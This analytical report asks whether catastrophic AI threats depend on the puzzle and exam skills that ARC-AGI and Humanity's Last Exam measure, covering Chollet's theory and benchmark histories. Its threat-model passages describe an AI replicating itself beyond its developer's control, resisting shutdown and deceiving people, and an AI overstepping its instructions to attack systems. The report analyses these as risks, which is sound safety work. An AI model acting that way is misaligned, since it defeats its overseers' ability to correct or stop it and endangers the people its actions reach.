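# Whether catastrophic AI threats require the skills that ARC-AGI and expert exams test

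## What the tests ask and what the threats involve

ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam are two of the best-known tests of artificial intelligence. ARC-AGI is a series of three puzzle tests so far, in which each task follows a rule the solver has not seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, publishes the series. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions at the edge of academic knowledge. When HLE and the latest version of ARC-AGI came out, the best AI models at the time failed nearly all of both tests.

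Commentators have often used such failures to gauge how far AI still has to go. ARC Prize wrote "AGI remains unsolved" beside the results of its 2025 contest, whose grand prize nobody had won. The foundation defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, said that there is no AGI until every version of ARC-AGI is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. Neither remark is about danger, but someone who believes general intelligence is distant could easily conclude that catastrophe is distant too, and would then have a reason to put off safeguards. That conclusion follows only if the feared catastrophes depend on the skills in the tests.

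OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra has since almost fully solved ARC-AGI-3 in one test setup, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026. The question is therefore now partly about what AI could already do while the puzzles were unsolved, and partly about the next hard test. That test is likely to be ARC-AGI-4. The foundation plans to launch it in early 2027 with tasks that call for new ideas, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

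### Puzzles without words

Each task in the first two versions of ARC-AGI gives the solver a few example pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, and then a new input for which the solver must draw the output. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. In an invented example, every input shows several coloured shapes on a black background, and exactly one shape has a hole. The output shows only that shape, with the hole filled in the colour of the smallest shape in the input. The solver has to infer this rule from three pairs, ignore irrelevant differences, such as position, and apply the rule to shapes that appear in none of the examples. This report uses the term "novel-puzzle abstraction" for the skill of inferring an unfamiliar rule from a few examples or by trial and error, then applying it.

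People find ARC-AGI tasks easy. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that an average task takes a person about 30 seconds in version 1 and about 300 seconds in version 2, which requires multi-step reasoning.

Version 3 drops the example pairs and puts the solver inside a game. ARC Prize's launch notice, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says there are "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. In the official setup, ARC Prize tells an AI model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so the model must find out what counts as winning.

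One of these games, code-named cd82, contains a container, some paint and a target picture in the top left corner. One key turns the container and another dips it in paint. To pass a level, the player turns the container the right way and dips it to recreate the target. The whole difficulty is that players are not given this description. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 replays and reasoning logs, shows how a model can fail here. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had noted by its fourth move that one key rotates the container, and by its sixth it had noted the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a simulation of sand.

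Such misreadings were common. GPT-5.5 played another game, ls20, as if it were the arcade game Breakout. In ls20, the player must match the colour, shape and rotation of a target and reach it before running out of energy, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*.

The foundation checked the games for novelty and fairness. Its designers asked whether one program could solve two different games while being less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too alike. To test fairness, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed every level on first sight.

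### An exam with short answers

HLE questions, by contrast, are in technical English (about 14% also need an image), and most readers could not begin to answer them without specialist knowledge. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, and a third asks for the types of reaction in a three-step chemical cascade. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and biology and medicine together make up 11%.

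How the organisers chose the questions matters for interpreting the scores. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 specialists, most of them professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote questions in competition for a $500,000 prize pool. The organisers tested every question on several leading AI models and rejected those the models could answer. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse, on average, than random guessing. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this stage, and human reviewers reduced them to the final 2,500.

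Initial low scores were therefore partly a result of the design, as the organisers acknowledge. Current models will always look weak on a test made up of questions they get wrong, whatever else they can do.

The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presented the exam as the final closed-ended academic test of its kind. "Closed-ended" means each question has a known answer that a grader can check quickly. The version published in *Nature* a year later called the exam only an expert-level test of this type.

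### What the designers left out

ARC-AGI and the expert exams are both narrow by design. ARC-AGI is meant to measure reasoning apart from knowledge, so it leaves out what people learn at school or from their culture. ARC-AGI-3 games contain no letters or numbers, no pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". Players need only what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that things fall, that shapes have symmetries and insides, and that some objects pursue goals. After Astra's result, ARC Prize added that the games are deterministic, have closed-ended mechanics and goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

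Humanity's Last Exam excluded open-ended questions and matters of opinion because no automatic grader could mark them. It also prohibited content related to weapons of mass destruction. A high score on its biology questions therefore indicates broad specialist knowledge, but is only indirect evidence about any ability that would worry a weapons expert.

ARC-AGI leans towards testing fluid ability, which is skill at solving problems that experience has not prepared the solver for. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills emphasises this ability. HLE leans towards testing learned ability, which psychologists usually call crystallised and which consists of the facts, methods and habits of work the solver already has. In practice, both tests draw on both abilities. Much of HLE's mathematics needs reasoning as well as recall, and a new ARC puzzle can be familiar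 to a model that has practised on thousands like it. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning on an earlier version, used the correct code numbers for ARC colours although nobody had supplied them, which suggests that the model had met a good deal of ARC material in training.

The same paper makes an argument about the economy that also bears directly on danger. It argues that today's reasoning models can automate work in any domain where the underlying model has enough knowledge and there is exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Programming meets both conditions. If this is right, a system with modest fluid ability can still do a great deal wherever learned ability and feedback are plentiful. Someone who wants to infer safety from an unsolved puzzle test would have to show that the dangerous task lies outside such domains, which requires examining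 the task itself rather than puzzle scores.

### Four threats

A threat model is a description of how an AI ability could lead to serious harm, including who would act and what they would need. Much of the public discussion of AI catastrophe is about four threat models.

In the biological weapons threat, a person or small group wants to cause mass death by disease but lacks some of the expertise. An AI model gives them enough help to cause an outbreak they could not have caused with ordinary sources. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the improvement over what the same person could do with the internet or other ordinary tools.

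In cyber offence, the attacker may be a criminal group, a government, or an AI system that oversteps its instructions. The attacker breaks into computer systems and commits theft or sabotage, or cuts off services such as hospitals and power, at a scale or speed that defenders cannot match.

In autonomous replication, the AI system itself is the actor. It keeps copies of itself running on computers its developer does not control, and secures the resources to keep them running, until nobody can easily switch it off. The harm then depends on what the copies do.

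AI developers automate AI research by handing more and more of their own work to AI systems. The threat is that progress becomes so fast that safety work, law and public institutions fall behind. This would kill nobody directly, but it could make other dangers arrive sooner and concentrate power in whichever company or state is ahead.

All four threats involve language and draw on existing knowledge, both of which ARC-AGI is designed to exclude. They also involve long pieces of work with no answer key, which HLE excludes. The tests may still be relevant, because a skill can matter to a task even when the test of that skill looks nothing like the task.

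### Necessary, sufficient, or merely rising together

"You need general intelligence for that" can mean three things about how a skill relates to a threat. The skill may be necessary, so that no one can carry out the threat without it. It may be sufficient, so that any system with it can carry out the threat. Or the skill and the ability to carry out the threat may merely tend to improve together, because more computing power and better training raise both.

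HLE's organisers write that high accuracy on the test would not alone suggest that a system can do research autonomously. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating it would not prove AGI, and repeated this when Astra came close. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for large language models, agreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. His doubts about the test did not reassure him about safety, because he was less confident about what new risks the model might bring, given how little outsiders know about how it works.

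ARC Prize argues that AI agents in general need the skill its games test. At work, agents will meet unfamiliar websites, tools and workflows that nobody has described to them, and they will have to form a theory, test it and drop it if it fails. ARC Prize expects agents to fail there in much the same ways as they fail in the games. If that is right, an AI breaking into an unfamiliar network or an AI researching a puzzling result would need the same skill, and a system that cannot work out the game cd82 should get stuck on both tasks.

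Evidence that two abilities improve together doesn't show that one requires the other. According to the launch notice for ARC-AGI-3, earlier versions "predicted and tracked" breakthroughs such as reasoning models and coding agents. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's scores as 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. One would expect high scores on both if hacking depends on the abstraction needed to solve novel puzzles, but also if a larger and better-trained model improves at everything.

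How strongly an unsolved test counts as evidence against the danger depends on which of the three claims is true. It counts only to the extent that the test is less likely to remain unsolved if the danger has arrived than if it has not. If the skill is strictly necessary for the threat and the test measures it perfectly, an unsolved test rules the danger out. If the skill has nothing to do with the threat, an unsolved test provides no evidence either way. If the abilities merely rise together, it provides some evidence against the danger. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the test would remain unsolved in half of the cases where the danger had arrived and in nine-tenths of those where it had not. A person who started at even odds should then put the chance of danger at about 36%, which is still too high to justify removing a safeguard. If the skill is sufficient for the threat but not necessary,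 an AI that solved the test would be dangerous, but one that failed it might still be able to cause the same harm in other ways.

A low score shows a lack of skill only if the test setup lets the skill appear. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of changing the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use. Under the official harness, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of the game cd82. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own harness, which retained the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

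### Three checks on a claim of necessity

For example, a program doesn't need to be able to read to beat a chess champion. The opposite claim has some plausibility, because strong human players have usually learned a lot from books and a player who could not read would be at a disadvantage. Three checks show what is wrong with that claim.

One is substitution, or whether a person or a tool can supply the missing skill. A chess program that cannot read a scoresheet needs only an operator to type in the opponent's moves. Harnesses do something similar for AI models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote each game's mechanism as a program, tested it against what had happened so far, and used it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% with no change to the model. Substitution is limited,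 however, because a tool built on its maker's understanding helps with the problems its maker understood. When the ARC Prize Foundation tried harnesses that researchers had built around a few of its games, one raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Anyone building a threat model therefore has to ask whether the actor would have access to a person or tool that could fill the gap.

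Another way to test whether a task requires a skill is to look for a precedent, meaning a system that did the task despite being weak in the skill. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 although it could not read a newspaper. One clear precedent shows that the skill is not necessary, but no number of failures can show that it is, because each may have some other cause. It is hard to be sure that a system was weak in the skill. OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in the mathematics of networks, when its official ARC-AGI-3 score was below 8%. This may mean that research mathematics does not require the skill tested by the ARC-AGI-3 games. But the improvement from changing two settings suggests that the model had more of that skill than its score showed, which would weaken the precedent. A precedent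 also has to cover the whole task, so a program that only solves chess endgames would not show what beating a champion requires.

The last check is to add the skill to the system, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the outcome changes. Adding a text reader to the chess program, for example, doesn't change how well it plays. This check is the closest to an experiment, and it can distinguish skills that matter from skills that only accompany success. If nothing changes, the skill may be useless, or the system may lack something else it needs, just as a better engine doesn't help a car without wheels. If the outcome improves, the skill helped in that setting, though another approach might have worked as well.

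All three answers depend on what one counts as part of the task. If the chess program had to enter a tournament without an operator, it would have to find the announcement, fill in the form and answer the organiser's letters, so reading would become essential unless some tool did it. The four threats differ in whether people are there to help the AI. A would-be poisoner, a criminal gang or the staff of an AI company can step in with their own judgement when the AI meets something strange. An AI system that replicates on its own has no such partner by definition, apart from people it might pay or deceive, so any weakness in handling unfamiliar situations would be harder to make up for.

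## The theory that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the first version of ARC-AGI to illustrate a theory. Most of the paper is about what the word "intelligence" ought to mean and why the usual ways of measuring it in machines are flawed. It offers the best theoretical support for the view that AI can't do anything catastrophic while it is bad at unfamiliar puzzles, although Chollet does not draw that conclusion in it.

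Researchers had long measured AI by its skill at particular tasks, such as chess and video games. Chollet objects that developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more data. Deep Blue's programmers put a great deal of chess knowledge into it by hand, and its victory over Kasparov taught researchers little about thinking in general. With enough data, a program could play a game perfectly by looking up the best move for every position in a table, but it would be useless at any other game. In both cases the skill comes from the developers' work and budget, and is a poor guide to how the system would handle anything they had not prepared it for.

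Chollet has since made much the same complaint about large language models. The headline quotation from his June 2024 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, is "They're confusing skill and intelligence". According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he has also argued that the field's focus on ever-larger models blurred the line between memorised skills and general intelligence.

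### The definition and the formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill it gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. In simplified form, his formula is:

**Intelligence = average, over a scope of tasks, of: generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)**

The terms come from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a task, the relevant program is the shortest one that performs it to a required standard.

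- **Priors** are the share of that program that the system already has when it starts.
- **Experience** is the useful information about the program that the system receives while it learns. An example with nothing left to teach adds nothing, but a lesson that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again each time it comes round.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the program that remains to be found even by someone who has the shortest perfect solution to the practice examples. It is zero if whatever works in practice also works in the test, so a system earns no credit for a test it has fully rehearsed.
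- **Scope** is the range of tasks over which one takes the average. Chollet thinks no system is good at everything. People, he notes, are good at finding a short route through a set of points and bad at finding the longest one.

The full formula also gives more weight to valuable tasks and to higher levels of skill, and allows for different courses of training. It leaves out computing power, time and energy, so a system that learned from two examples would still count as highly intelligent even if it used a power station's entire output to do so.

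Suppose two systems learn a new card game from the same practice games. Both practise until they win six games out of ten against the same club player. The practice games lack half of what a good player needs, so generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Both systems already know what trumps are, which is a tenth of the solution, so their priors are 0.1. System A learns quickly, and its experience adds up to 0.4. System B has to repeat the same lessons many times, and its experience adds up to 4.9.

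System A therefore scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), which is 1. System B scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 4.9), which is 0.1. If the scope also includes a board game on which A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.2, A averages 0.8 and B averages 0.15.

Yet the two systems play cards equally well, and anyone who played them for money would lose about as much to either. If the rules changed, System A might be playing as well as before after an evening's practice, while System B might need two weeks.

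Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a task. Chollet offered ARC as a practical substitute. He designed it to hold priors constant by using only core knowledge. It keeps experience small by giving few examples, and keeps generalisation difficulty high by making every task new. He admitted in the paper that he had not established the test's validity, meaning whether its scores predict performance at anything else.

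*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in the form of a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. This dispute over the definition matters little for safety. Under either view, poor ARC-AGI scores are evidence of safety only if dangerous tasks require efficient learning and ARC-AGI measures it.

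### Why a poor learner might be safe

Chollet's theory offers a reason to expect, as ARC Prize does, that AI agents will get stuck on unfamiliar work as they do in its games. His paper emphasises situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. An attacker might meet one in software that an organisation's staff wrote and never published, where skill gained from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data does not help. ARC Prize extends this idea to research, listing skill acquisition, abstraction and general reasoning as "pre-requisites" of an intelligence that can accelerate innovation.

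A few such situations could stop a long piece of work. If a plan contains five of them and the system has a 50% chance of getting through each, it will complete the plan only about 3% of the time, even if it does every routine step correctly.

Human opponents make this harder, since they create new situations on purpose. Defenders who notice an attack can close the route it used, change what the attacker sees, and watch for the same behaviour elsewhere. Chollet's paper gives the example of OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. It beat the reigning world champions in 2019, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably.

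Chollet's theory explains why a champion could be so easy to exploit. He separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which is a fixed set of abilities for one task. The public was playing against a skill program that could not learn from their play while they studied it and adjusted, and a strategy that beat one copy would beat every copy.

An AI attacker could likewise start well ahead of the defenders and still lose if they learn faster than it does and the contest lasts long enough for this to matter. But an attacker that breaks in once, takes what it wants and leaves may be finished before the defenders have learned anything. OpenAI Five beat the champions before other players learned to exploit its weaknesses.

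### Chollet on risk and the intelligence explosion

Chollet's best-known views on AI risk concern whether AI could improve itself at a runaway pace. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces today's debate back to Good's argument.

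Chollet has published several essays on AI and its dangers. "The Singularity Is Not Coming" (2012) argues that scientific progress has stayed linear although the resources invested in it have grown exponentially. "What Worries Me About AI" (2018) warns that companies will use AI to manipulate their users. He published his main attack on the idea of an intelligence explosion in November 2017.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1998 coined the term "seed AI" for a first AI able to start such a loop of self-improvement, wrote a long answer to that essay. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes the essay passage by passage. As quoted there, Chollet holds that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving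 the brain alone. He points out that exceptionally intelligent people do not have exceptional power over the world. He also argues that civilisation as a whole designs AI, using books, computers and accumulated science, and that individual brains were never the main bottleneck. If one part of such a system starts to improve itself, he says, other parts become bottlenecks, and "antagonistic processes" arise to "squash it".

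Yudkowsky answers that the differences between people are a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design. No person could have worked out the game of Go alone and then beaten its masters, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself. He replies to Chollet's claim about bottlenecks that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, which would still be a great deal. He also cites the world economy, which has grown exponentially for a long time because people find ways around shortages.

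The figures for world economic growth seem to rule out Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a system can generate as much useful experience as it needs. Researchers often have to wait for an experiment and then argue about what the results mean. Yudkowsky also accepts that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear. He blames bureaucracy and expects a single AI agent to avoid the problem, but he gives no measurements to support that expectation.

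Later work has made the dispute more precise without settling it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, identifies limited computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each new generation as the two main obstacles to such an explosion. Its model still allows the feedback from better AI software to outpace diminishing returns. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out, so AI can help build better AI without causing an explosion. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running experiments under human direction.

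Chollet may have softened his view of an intelligence explosion slightly. Yudkowsky's reply gives the title of Chollet's 2017 essay as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", while Chollet's website now lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". The website's one-line summary still attributes the idea to a "profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of self-improving systems, so his thesis has changed less than the title. After GPT-6 Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in a post that Chollet reviewed. That shows he takes the process seriously enough to measure, but he could still expect it to be gradual.

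Even if Chollet's 2017 essay was right, it would be reassuring about only the most extreme form of one of the four threats. Linear progress in AI would also reach dangerous levels, just later than exponential progress would. An AI good enough to help a criminal carry out an attack would be equally dangerous whether it came from an intelligence explosion or from thirty years of steady engineering.

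### Why bought skill can be as dangerous as learned skill

In his 2019 paper, Chollet concedes that skill at a task is the right thing to measure when performing that task is itself the goal. He treats this as a narrow exception because he is interested in general intelligence. But people who intend harm usually want a particular task done. In the theory's terms, the skill program causes the damage, regardless of the process that produced it. For example, a hospital that loses its records to an attacker suffers the same harm however efficiently the attacker learned the necessary skills.

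Inefficient learning doesn't make the resulting skill scarce, because developers pay for the training once and can then copy the result. MIRI's reply contrasts this with people, who have to start from scratch every generation. As a hypothetical example, if an AI needed a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn a trade, and the practice cost $100 million, that would come to $100 each across a million copies, far less than it costs to train an apprentice. Someone who misuses the system might pay even less by renting it for an hour or stealing it.

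Training a model for harmless work can also teach it skills that are useful for causing a catastrophe. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train models in programming, biology and AI research, and ARC Prize's two conditions for automating work, enough knowledge and exact feedback, can hold for harmful work as easily as for harmless work. One objection is that models gain only the skills developers think to train, that responsible companies do not set out to produce a skilled attacker, and that nobody can collect training data for a catastrophe that has never happened. This objection has some merit, but it underestimates how far skills overlap. An unprecedented catastrophe can also involve familiar tasks, which a model may have learned to do without any data on the catastrophe itself.

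Copying also makes it easier to try a plan many times. The plan with a 3% chance of success would succeed at least once in a hundred independent attempts about 96% of the time. A defender of Chollet's argument can fairly object that copies of one model are not independent. If they all misunderstand the same thing, as GPT-5.5 misread ARC-AGI-3 games, a hundred copies may get stuck at the same place. A failed attempt that alerts somebody also makes the next one harder. The chance of at least one success could therefore be anywhere between 3%, the chance for a single attempt, and 96%.

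An inefficient learner stalls when its task changes faster than anyone can supply the skills it lacks. The developer can supply them by retraining the model, which may take months, while a human partner can help within minutes by explaining, for example, what an odd message means. Even very slow learning is enough for a task that stays the same for years. But if opponents change the task every day, retraining will come too late, and the system needs either a capable partner or the ability to learn quickly by itself.

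Current models can learn by themselves to some degree. Unlike OpenAI Five, which was frozen, they can take in new information while they work, keep notes and revise their plans. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By Chollet's standards this is not yet human efficiency, because he also counts the huge amount of training that came before. But defenders would face only the trained model, and if it adapts to them in an afternoon, the amount of data it was trained on does not make it less dangerous.

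The definition is therefore more useful for predicting where skill gained through extensive training or built-in knowledge should fall short than for ruling a threat in or out. Such skill should go furthest in tasks that change slowly, give quick and exact feedback, and have a person available to handle surprises. It should fail soonest in tasks with none of these features.

### Which threats should demand the most novelty

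This reasoning puts the four threats in a rough order, which the evidence on each threat can confirm or overturn. The table starts with the threat that seems to require the AI itself to handle unfamiliar situations the least.

| Threat | What would be new to the AI | Who could help it | Does an opponent adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Little, if the person mainly lacks existing knowledge | The person doing the work | Mostly not, until after an outbreak begins |
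| Cyber offence | Details of each target | Often a human attacker | Yes, if defenders notice in time |
| Automation of AI research | Unexplained results and the need for new ideas | The company's research staff | No |
| Autonomous replication | Whatever it meets outside its developer's control | Nobody, except people it pays or deceives | Yes, for as long as it survives |

Biology comes first because the AI in this threat model acts mainly as an adviser. It draws on knowledge that specialists already have, while the person does the laboratory work. This ranking considers only the AI's share of the work. The person may well fail in the laboratory, and the AI's advice may not prevent that. The threat would rank higher if the person needed something that no specialist had made.

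A single break-in and a long campaign belong in different places in the table, which doesn't have room for both. A single break-in favours skill acquired through prior training, because many targets share common software, even if their details differ, and an attacker usually finds out at once whether a step has worked. A long campaign against alert defenders who keep changing their systems is much closer to the public's matches against OpenAI Five.

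The ranking of AI research is the least certain. No opponent is trying to stop it, much of it is programming with measurable results, and experts can help an AI that gets stuck. If the aim is only to speed up research, it might belong above cyber offence. It ranks lower here because full automation would remove the experts, and the AI would then have to notice on its own when a whole line of research had stopped making sense.

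Each step of autonomous replication may be ordinary, such as renting a server or installing software, but the difficulty is in keeping it going. An AI system would have to deal with every closed account and unfamiliar error without a reliable partner, while its developer, hosting companies and possibly governments looked for it. If all the copies shared a weakness, those looking for them would need to find it only once.

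If this order is right, models that still do badly on unfamiliar puzzles should be able to give useful advice on biology and carry out single break-ins, but not sustain their own replication. A model that failed such puzzles but kept running for months while people tried to shut it down would be strong evidence against the theory. So would a finding that novices in a laboratory gained nothing from knowledgeable models until those models also became good at puzzles.

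The order of the four threats could change depending on how long each struggle lasted. Any of them would require the AI to handle far more novelty in a long struggle against people who studied the system and changed their defences in response. Even a biological attack would become such a struggle if the attacker relied on the AI to stay ahead of investigators for years.

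## How the puzzle and exam scores rose, and what they measured

For the first five years of ARC-AGI, the results fitted Chollet's theory well. Language models trained on much of the public internet failed at puzzles that take an ordinary person 30 seconds. In the two years since December 2024, AI systems have nearly solved all three versions. Much of the rise in scores came from better models, but much also came from practice on similar puzzles and, for ARC-AGI-3, a change in what the test setup let a model remember.

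### From 20% to o3

The first contest on ARC-AGI-1, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force, searching through combinations of simple, hand-written grid operations for one that fitted the examples. According to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3*, this approach remained dominant for the next three years. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a system adjusts its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) during the test.

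Large language models did much worse. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o only about 5% in 2024. The foundation says this is because a model that answers straight away can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data. The newest models that answer this way still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

Scores rose with reasoning models such as o3, which OpenAI had trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" for o3, which solved 75.7% of the puzzles within the foundation's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had included ARC's public practice puzzles in o3's training, so the format was not new to the model. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

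### ARC-AGI-2 and the effect of practice

ARC-AGI-2 was meant to be harder for these reasoning systems. When it came out in March 2025, language models without reasoning scored 0% and public reasoning systems scored in single digits (ARC Prize, 2025).

The best entry in that year's contest, from a team at NVIDIA, scored 24.03% at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, and commercial models without those limits already scored higher. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. The company Poetiq raised Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% by making it check and revise its answers repeatedly, which cost about $30 a puzzle. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's new model had scored 90.4% by July 2026.

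The contest entries caught up within months. ARC Prize released its 2026 results on 4 December, and Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private puzzles. Three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won in earlier years. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports the score and the prize.

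*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another top-ranked entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, running for twelve hours on only four graphics cards. Several copies of an open-source language model independently write and test programs that might solve a puzzle, and another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In March 2025, no public AI system could do what this one does offline. If a threat depended on the skill that ARC-AGI-2 tests, the scarcity of that skill would no longer offer any protection.

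It is harder to say how much of that skill is general. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes a simple way to prepare for a puzzle test without seeing the hidden questions. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats this for millions of puzzles. After that, few hidden puzzles will be very different from something the model has practised. In Chollet's formula, this lowers the generalisation difficulty, so a given score is evidence of less intelligence than before.

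ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with both early versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its main evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour code without being given it. But ARC Prize says it does not know how much the practice helped.

Some very small systems are another reason for caution about high scores. CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in 2025, has only 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. It starts from random numbers and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, yet it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. It cannot read text or write code, so it could not carry out any part of the four threats. Although 20% is far from a full score, the result shows that a system can have some skill at novel-puzzle abstraction and nothing else that an attacker would need.

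### How to read an ARC-AGI-3 score

A score of 10% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean that the AI won a tenth of the games. For each level it completes, the foundation compares the number of actions it took with the number taken by a fairly efficient person playing for the first time, and squares the ratio:

**Level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²**

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last a third. To limit costs, testers stop a model on any level where it has used five times as many actions as a typical person.

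These rules push low scores even lower. If a model completed only the first level of every five-level game and took four times as many actions as the person, it would score about 0.4%. The scores at launch in March 2026 were similar: 0.50% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok 4.20.

ARC Prize wrote "Humans score 100%" in its launch notice because people had completed every game and the scale treats an efficient first-time player as 100%. But OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

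Language models were also not the best AI players at first. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, the winner was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture on the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mainly through well-directed trial and error. The full test uses different games, so this score is only loosely comparable with the launch scores. Still, the "under 1%" figure covered only general-purpose models in one setup, so it did not show the limit of what AI could do in such games.

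### What the test let models remember

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under the official harness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2% on 24 July. OpenAI was puzzled that its model could solve open problems in mathematics but did so badly at simple games. Its engineers reviewed the model's attempts and found two causes in the harness.

The more damaging one was that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose the model works out on its tenth turn that one key rotates an object, the object has to match a target, and three more presses should make them match. It presses the key once. On its eleventh turn, it can see its past moves and the brief notes it wrote beside them, but not the reasoning behind the plan. It has to work out the game from the beginning again, and again on the turn after that.

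The harness also deleted the oldest part of a game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the limit left room for only about 40 pictures. By the hundredth move, the record no longer included what had happened when the model first tried each key.

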